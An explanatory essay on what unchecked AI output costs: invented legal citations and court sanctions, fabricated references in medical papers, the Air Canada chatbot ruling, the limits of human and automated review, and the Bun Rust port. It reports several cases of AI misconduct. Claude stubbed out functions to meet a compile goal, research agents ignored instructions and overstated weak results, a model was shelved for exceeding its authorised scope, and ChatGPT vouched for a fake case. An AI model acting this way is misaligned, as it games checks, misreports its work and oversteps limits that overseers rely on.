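Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had 1,455 entries by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 entries by 10 October, an increase of about five a day. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker, probably the same one, with 2,203 entries, and dates 1,264 of them to 2026.

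Most of the people caught using unchecked text in court are representing themselves. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that, as of April 2026, one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents, involving 803 people representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges.

The largest financial penalty from a US court on Charlotin's list came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers for $12 million. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) follows the case through the court's orders. Nobody has published the prompt, and Couvrette's lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, says he never used AI. The judge, Mark Clarke, cited unrebutted evidence that Couvrette had probably used AI to draft the briefs.

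Between January and May 2025, her side filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases. The brothers' lawyers identified the first two on 4 April and suggested in their own brief that AI had invented them. Her side's next brief, four weeks later, cited six more. Brigandi then filed amended versions that dropped the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported.

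Lawyers can easily check a case in a citator, a database that shows whether it exists and how later courts have treated it. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) recounts that Clarke found the lawyers had taken no steps to do so. He dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently and fined Brigandi $15,500, at $500 for each of the 15 cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. He later ordered Brigandi and a local lawyer to pay $94,704.38 of the other side's legal fees, which brought the total to $110,204.38. In July 2026, the plaintiffs appealed later rulings in the case.

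That total is a poor guide to what an unchecked citation usually costs, because Clarke was also punishing what he called an attempted cover-up. In another Oregon case, a firm that had filed two AI-generated citations promptly admitted it, took steps to correct it and avoided sanctions. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers who file false citations still win because they were right on the merits.

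### Prompting again instead of looking it up

Several lawyers tried to fix the errors by going back to the model. In the Louisiana case that opens the AFP report, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were absent from the rulings cited or misrepresented them.

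A lawyer in a New York trademark case ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He filed further false citations after the court challenged him, and the judge entered a default judgment against his client, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem widely known, ChatGPT answered yes when a lawyer asked whether one of the cases it had invented was real.

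Asking the model for more assurance did not verify these lawyers' cases. A better first prompt might have produced fewer invented cases, but the lawyers would still have had to look up every case to know which ones were real. Output from better tools also needs checking. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test in which commercial legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering, gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. The rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

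The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) describes an Oregon lawyer who filed a brief with at least 15 invented cases, even though his office had a policy against using AI for legal research. He had left some of the research to staff and did not check the citations. By his account, the invented cases came from an "unverified search engine" that his staff had used.

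A lawyer at an Illinois firm used ChatGPT for part of a brief and relied on colleagues to review her work. Other partners reviewed the brief, but none of them looked up the cases, and the lead lawyer did not consider doing so part of his final review. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the court fined the firm $50,000 and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $10,000.

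### References in research papers

Scientific papers can contain invented references just as legal briefs can contain invented cases, but no opposing lawyer has a reason to look for them. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University searched for such references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in The Lancet. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. A program checked each reference that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, against the record for that identifier. If the details did not match, the program searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

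The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. HealthDay (2026) gives the total number of papers as 2,471,758, so about 0.11% were affected, or one in 880. The rate is low, but it rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (end of year) |
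| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The widely reported twelvefold rise comes from the last column. The share of papers affected rose about sixfold from 2023 to 2025. The twelvefold figure is higher partly because affected papers came to contain more fabricated references each, and partly because it compares 2023 with the end of 2025 rather than the whole year.

Topaz has called the findings conservative. The audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, which probably include many fakes, since a nonexistent article has no identifier of its own. The researchers also estimated that 91% of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but they did not estimate how many fabrications the program missed, as Practical Neurology (2026) points out.

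Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a much larger number of invented references. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references and counted those they could not find. Some titles had always been missing because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the excess over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues also used, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social science and law preprints. If the trend held for the rest of the year, the four collections they studied would contain about 147,000 invented references from 2025.

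For PubMed Central, that rate is about twenty times what the Lancet audit implies for the end of 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because they matched titles leniently. But the excess could include some real sources if authors now cite more material that the databases do not cover. The method also cannot identify which references were invented. Both studies found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

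### From an invented reference to a patient

One paper in the Lancet audit, published in a cancer journal in 2025, compared ways of joining the ureters to the bowel after bladder surgery. Of the 30 references checked, 18 were fabricated. Each fake reference fit the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors, and was dated 2023 or 2024. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz said that other papers were already citing some of the fake references, and that some appeared in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

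The authors, the reviewers or the journal could have found the problem by searching for the 18 titles. Peer review evidently does not routinely include this check, and did not before language models either, since earlier reviews found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals. Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. In the urology case, the only known harm is the contaminated reviews, and nobody has documented a patient who received worse treatment because of them.

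Topaz and colleagues also could not determine whether a model was responsible for any given fabrication, and they name paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source. But the pattern across the literature suggests that models are the main cause of the rise. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use. Most appeared in small numbers in papers whose other references were real, as one would expect if authors had accepted a model's suggestions without looking them all up.

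A more detailed prompt may not have helped these authors. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes a test in which GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders. The model invented 17% of the references in general reviews and 24% in specialised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate varied more by subject, from 6% for major depression to 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The test did not include a prompt telling the model to cite only papers it could verify, so it does not rule out that other changes in wording could help.

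In the same test, GPT-4o gave 33 of the invented references a DOI, the permanent link that identifies a paper, and 21 of those links led to real but unrelated articles. An author who only clicked on one of these 21 links would have found a real paper, so an adequate check also required comparing its title with the one the model gave.

### Newspapers and magazines

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, although the authors named were real. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and had not checked it. Neither King Features, the syndicate that supplied the supplement, nor the newspaper caught the error before printing. Searching for each title on a bookseller's website would have revealed it. The harm to readers was slight, since at worst they looked for a book that did not exist, but it was more serious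 for the newspaper, which sells accurate information.

The writer could have prevented this error by giving the model publishers' catalogues and telling it to choose only from them, which would have left it much less to invent. He would still have needed to compare the list with the catalogues, but that takes minutes.

The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary as a direct quotation. Even a fair summary can be a false quotation, because quotation marks mean that the person used those exact words. A reporter can confirm the wording only from a recording, a transcript or the speaker, whatever the prompt asked for.

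Fake authorship is a separate problem from carelessness. In August 2025 Wired and Business Insider removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", apparently an invented freelance writer whose work seemed to be AI-generated. The Sun-Times freelancer would presumably have corrected his mistake if he had noticed it, but whoever submitted the Blanchard articles had no reason to check them, so telling writers to verify AI output would not have helped. The editors needed to confirm that the writer and the people she quoted existed. Journals face the same problem with paper mills, and auditing references cannot show whether an author was fraudulent or careless.

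### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

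In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided, which the tribunal said amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

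Moffatt's question was already clear, so rewording it was not the remedy. The airline could have tested the chatbot on common questions and compared the answers with its own policy. It could also have improved the chatbot's instructions, for example by having it quote the policy page. Nobody can read every reply before a customer sees it, so a chat service depends more on this advance work than a lawyer does.

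The decision does not specify what technology the chatbot used. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have been an older system with scripted replies, although people often cite the case as a warning about language models. The ruling is not a binding precedent. Its reasoning about responsibility does not depend on how the chatbot worked, however, and would apply equally to a language model.

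### What the counts leave out

All these records are based on errors that somebody found. Calculating how often unchecked use goes wrong would also require the total number of briefs, papers, articles and chatbot replies produced with AI, which nobody has. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts catch half of those. The list grows by 500. If lawyers file twice as many the next year and courts catch every fake, it grows by 2,000. The number of new entries has quadrupled, but the error rate is still 1%.

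Charlotin's list is open to this kind of distortion. It depends partly on tips from the public, which probably increase as the list becomes better known, and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. The growth from May to October is good evidence that courts are dealing with many more of these incidents, but it cannot show whether an individual AI-assisted brief has become riskier.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences over two years, half of them at a single conference in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 such references in 14 papers on computing education and calls them relatively rare. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they supplied, far above the rates in published papers. Many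 authors must therefore either avoid using models for references or remove most of the invented ones. The published rates do not show how many do each.

The records are also skewed towards errors that are easy to prove, such as citing a case or paper that doesn't exist. A real case that doesn't support the argument it is cited for is harder to spot, because somebody has to read it. A patient who follows bad advice at home may never find out that it was wrong, and the error won't appear in any database.

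### Who has to answer for the text

US courts have mostly applied rules that predate language models. Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules makes lawyers responsible for what they file, and Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, described this as a "gatekeeping role" while accepting that lawyers may use AI. A federal appeals court has held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. Another said in June 2026 that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing the document, so it generally does not matter whether a person or a program invented a cited case. The Oregon appeals court likewise held, in an order quoted by Law & Crime, that whoever signs the final brief certifies its citations, whether a colleague or a computer wrote the draft.

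The duty to check has limits, and under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In the winery case, Clarke said that a local lawyer does not ordinarily have to confirm the lead lawyer's citations, but must contribute more than a signature and a licence to practise in the state. Some of the rules are becoming more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist, and Texas has proposed a similar rule.

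The person who suffers from an error is not always responsible for it. Clarke found that Couvrette shared the blame for the false citations, but in the trademark case the client lost by default because of his lawyer's filings. Sanctions can punish a lawyer, but they may not restore the client's case.

Most publishers hold authors fully accountable for accuracy, and several major journals state that an AI tool cannot be an author, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*. Yet at the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. They had corrected or retracted the other 1.6%, but never because of those references. Preprint servers and conferences have started to respond more strictly. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*,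 cite a planned arXiv ban for researchers who use invented references and a statement from a major computational linguistics conference on rejecting papers that contain them.

The European Union's AI Act instead requires disclosure. Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that it is AI-generated. The timetable adopted with the Act in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The requirement does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

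This gives publishers a reason to put somebody in charge of the text but does not require them to verify it. The article does not specify what the reviewer must check. An editor might read an AI-generated report on a court ruling for style and clarity without looking up the ruling, and the publisher could still argue that no label was needed. If the publisher added the label, readers would know that AI generated the text but not whether anyone had confirmed that the ruling exists.

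## How well checking works, and when it can be reduced

An editor who checks an AI-generated report can still miss errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion more readily than the evidence warrants. Someone with this bias may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

To measure how well people check, a researcher needs a text whose errors are known. She can plant ten false statements in a model's summary, for example, and count how many a reviewer reports. The share he reports is his catch rate. He can't work out this rate in ordinary work because he doesn't know how many errors he missed.

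The test of 46 physicians described earlier used a similar design. The physicians resisted much less of the incorrect advice when they thought a cited source supported it. How well the same reviewers catch errors can therefore depend on the kind of error, and a catch rate from one experiment may not apply to a different text.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested whether highlighting parts of a text could make people check it better. According to Fortune (2024), 140 research professionals at Accenture wrote two executive summaries using ChatGPT output with varying amounts of highlighting, which marked passages as correct, possibly wrong or incomplete. The researchers call the highlighting "friction" because it is meant to slow the reader down.

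MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that some friction made work more accurate without adding significantly to the time it took, and that a moderate amount, with two kinds of highlighting, best balanced accuracy and speed.

Renée Richardson Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture, says in MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* that people tend to fixate on AI-generated content even when they know it may contain errors. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Want Better GenAI Results?*, she adds that they often overestimate their ability to find its flaws. If she is right, a general warning that the model makes mistakes may do little, because the people she describes already know that. Highlighting is more specific because it marks a particular sentence.

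Fortune describes the highlighting as part of a hypothetical tool, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to highlights than of whether a program can highlight the right passages. Correct placement matters because readers may check less carefully where nothing is highlighted. Suppose a reader catches 50% of errors in plain text, but with the tool she catches 90% of those in highlighted passages and 20% of those elsewhere. If the tool highlights 80% of the errors, she catches 76% of all errors. If it highlights only 40%, she catches 48%, slightly fewer than without the tool.

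### When a check pays

Even a reviewer who misses some errors may be worth paying. On average, a check pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an error > cost of checking

In a hypothetical case, 2% of a model's outputs contain an error, and checking an output costs $30 and catches 70% of errors. If an uncaught error would cost $5,000, each check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $70 on average, so it is worth doing. If the error would cost $1,000, the check saves $14 on average and is not worth doing. The check breaks even when an uncaught error would cost about $2,140.

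At a loss of $5,000 per error, the errors a reviewer misses still cost an average of $30 per output. Adding the reviewer's $30 fee brings the total cost of checked work to $60, compared with $100 for unchecked work. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would save another $21, less than his $30 fee. The saving would probably be below $21, because the errors the first reviewer missed are likely to be harder to see.

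The rule depends on knowing the error rate, which a user can estimate only by checking for a while. With a $5,000 loss and the same reviewer, checking costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.86%. To be 95% confident of that, the user would need about 500 checked outputs in a row in which the reviewer found no errors, which would cost $15,000 at $30 each. The evidence would also apply only to similar requests and the same model, so the user might have to start again after an update.

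An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. If all of them fall in one tenth of the outputs, the rate in that tenth is 20%. If a user can recognise those outputs, it is worth checking them even when the loss from an error is only $1,000, because each check saves $140. The user can leave the rest unchecked. For example, a translator might check every number and negation in a machine translation and skim the greetings.

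The rule leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes and the cost of repairing the errors he finds. If he also changes 1% of the right answers into wrong ones, he removes errors from 1.4% of the outputs but adds them to 0.98%. At a loss of $5,000 per error, the net saving is then only $21 per output, which no longer covers the cost of the check.

The rule also leaves out who bears the loss. A lawyer who skips a check saves his own time, but his client may lose the case, which is one reason courts require lawyers to check whatever the calculation shows. Under the rule, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a 2% chance of losing $5,000, because both average $100. A small firm that could not survive the larger loss would be right to treat them differently.

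Finally, the catch rate may depend on the error rate. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 outputs has less reason to read the next one closely. A better model would make fewer errors, but the reviewer could be more likely to miss those that remain.

### Review capacity

Worthwhile checks may still not happen if nobody has time to do them. Software companies keep unusually good records of whether work is checked, because developers usually submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it is merged into the main code.

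In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per engineer came close to the goal in the tenth month. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use.

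The number of pull requests each reviewer handled also roughly doubled, and the share that any colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If output exactly doubled, then for every 100 changes made before, colleagues went from reviewing 89 to reviewing 136, about 50% more, while the number without human review rose from 11 to 64. A growing share of the reviews were approvals without comment, which could be due to automation bias, haste or code that needed no comment.

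Programs that review code filled some of the gap, and within months of the announcement they covered more pull requests than people did. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. This is the study's best evidence for reducing human review. Perhaps the lost reviews caught few serious errors, or the programs caught the same errors.

However, developers only undo a change when they notice something wrong with it, and a subtle fault may take longer to appear than the study lasted. People also review code to learn how it works, and counts of undone changes do not measure whether they learn this. The company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged it, so other firms may see smaller gains in output and less strain on reviewers.

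Studies of open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, give a mixed picture:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with a trace was typically about 8 points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users caused it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before agents were in use.
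- *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code won approval faster than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

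These findings are compatible. AI-generated code can receive less review overall and still take more work when someone does review it.

AI review may only partly relieve the pressure on reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes under review were valid. An AI comment can save a reviewer from searching for a fault, but the comment also has to be checked. The study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume. Its interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead developers to adopt AI review, so the correlation between the two does not show that AI review causes the heavy workloads.

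People outside companies face the same pressure from strangers. Hackaday's *The Curl Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports because bogus AI-generated ones overwhelmed them. A model can write such a report in seconds, but a developer still has to find out whether the bug exists. A commenter on the article suggested charging a small refundable fee to submit a report, which would shift part of the burden of checking back to the sender.

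For more than half a century, Donald Knuth, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, has encouraged readers to look for errors in his work, and he rewards the first to report each one. Knuth (2026) writes in *Recent News* that because of AI he is receiving "more reports than I can possibly handle" and has to impose a temporary moratorium. According to a Vietnamese press report, Kiến Thức's *AI khiến Donald Knuth quá tải*, errors reported after 25 November 2026 must wait until he has updated the error lists for the books concerned.

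Knuth's problem is different from curl's. When he spot-checked recent reports, most described errors that other readers had already found, so many of the reports may have been correct. He still has to read a correct report to learn that it is a duplicate. He does not dismiss the tools, and on the same page he thanks a reader who used Claude to find a serious bug in one of his old programs.

Knuth's page also lists some difficult exercises in which nobody has reported a mistake. He thinks the most likely reason is that nobody has checked them carefully, and he asks readers to write to him if they have examined one and found it entirely correct. Similarly, if a company's developers rarely undo AI-generated changes, it could be because the code is good or because nobody is checking it carefully.

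### Work that a machine can check

The case for less human supervision is strongest where a program can do the checking. At the illustrative error rate of 2%, an automatic test that costs ten cents and catches 95% of errors would reduce the rate to 0.1%. Even with a possible loss of $5,000, paying a person to read the output would then save only $3.50 on average, far less than the $30 it costs. A test can also run on every output without lapses in attention, whereas human reviewers would have to choose a few.

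The argument depends on what the surviving 0.1% consists of. Different checks leave different errors behind:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which translates code so a computer can run it | The code obeys the rules of the programming language | Whether it does anything useful |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results in the cases tested | Cases with no test, and tests that expect the wrong thing |
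| Review by a second copy of the model | The second copy raised no objection | Errors that both copies miss |
| Formal proof | The stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms | Whether the statement means what its author intended, and whether it matters |

### The port of Bun

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computation at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He is not a neutral judge, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and was using a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5.

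The final change added about a million lines of code. Reading it all within the 11 days would have meant reading more than 60 lines a minute, day and night. Sumner instead relied on tests and on reviews by other copies of Claude. About 64 copies ran at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the fixes. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they caught code that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice.

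The tests provided evidence that did not depend on Claude's opinion. They were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed himself that the tests were not being skipped.

Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that both checked a condition and did necessary work. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust version ran it only in debugging builds, so the work was not done in the builds that users receive. Another came from a temporary value Claude had left in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some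 real projects exceeded the new limit.

The compiler was also a poor guide to progress for a time. When Sumner set the goal of getting all the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which met the goal without producing a working program. Sumner noticed long comments justifying such workarounds and told the reviewing copies to reject any code that needed one. The behaviour stopped within hours, but Sumner had to recognise the false success before he could change the instructions.

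A port is also unusually easy to specify. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and years of work had gone into its tests. But the port also copied at least one error from the original code into the Rust version. A client who asks for a new booking system has no earlier program to compare it with. A test can confirm that the software follows a particular refund rule, but the client still has to say which rule she wants.

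The result seems to work in practice. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, and that Anthropic's coding tool has run on it since June 2026. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) examined his copy of that tool and found the number of a version that had not yet been fully released. This supports the claim that Anthropic was using the port, but not the bug count.

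"One engineer supervising" also leaves out part of the human contribution. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* stresses that Sumner did more than request a rewrite. He spent about three hours working out how to translate patterns between the languages, tried the method on three files before applying it to 1,448, and watched the process for most of the 11 days. He also read parts of the old and new code side by side. After the merge, the team added continuous testing with generated inputs, which has led to about 15 proposed fixes that people review. Automatic checks let Sumner read far less of the code, but he guided the work throughout.

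### Mathematics with formal proofs

Formal proof goes further than testing because it covers every case a theorem describes. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If the kernel is sound, a proof that passes is valid whether a person, a model or a random process produced it.

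In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A mathematician checking those results still has to follow the argument, but for a formalised result she can concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses, which may fill one page when the proof fills fifty.

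She can't skip that page, because a formal statement may not mean what it seems to. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "a − b is never negative" therefore has a valid proof for these numbers, although a reader might assume ordinary subtraction, where 3 − 5 = −2. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" has a valid proof because there are no such numbers.

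The flaws in these examples are easy to spot, but in a research paper a flaw could be several definitions deep, and the kernel would still accept the proof. The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing, so mathematicians might still spend a great deal of time reading 722 correct proofs.

### Where people still had to intervene

In AI research, an agent can test whether its code runs or whether a model's score has improved, but it has no comparable test for whether an experiment answers an interesting question. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

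That figure covers successful tasks, so fewer than half of the successes were unattended from start to finish. Some of the others might have succeeded without help, since a person may step in to save time. But the figure is a reason not to treat an agent's success rate on long tasks as the rate at which it can succeed alone.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no automatic score. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

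The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but dismissed these hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand. They then presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. Both stopped with more than half their model budget unspent. They also broke explicit instructions, including a limit on the papers' length.

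The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts over dozens of rounds. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, so a lack of checking was not the main problem. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the study, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. The cost rule above assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, but here the reviewers caught errors and the papers remained unpublishable.

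Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software probably did not cause them. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Stronger models have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The experiment is better evidence that good engineering does not guarantee good research judgement than it is of what the best agents can do now.

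An agent can also take unauthorised steps while completing a task correctly. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.
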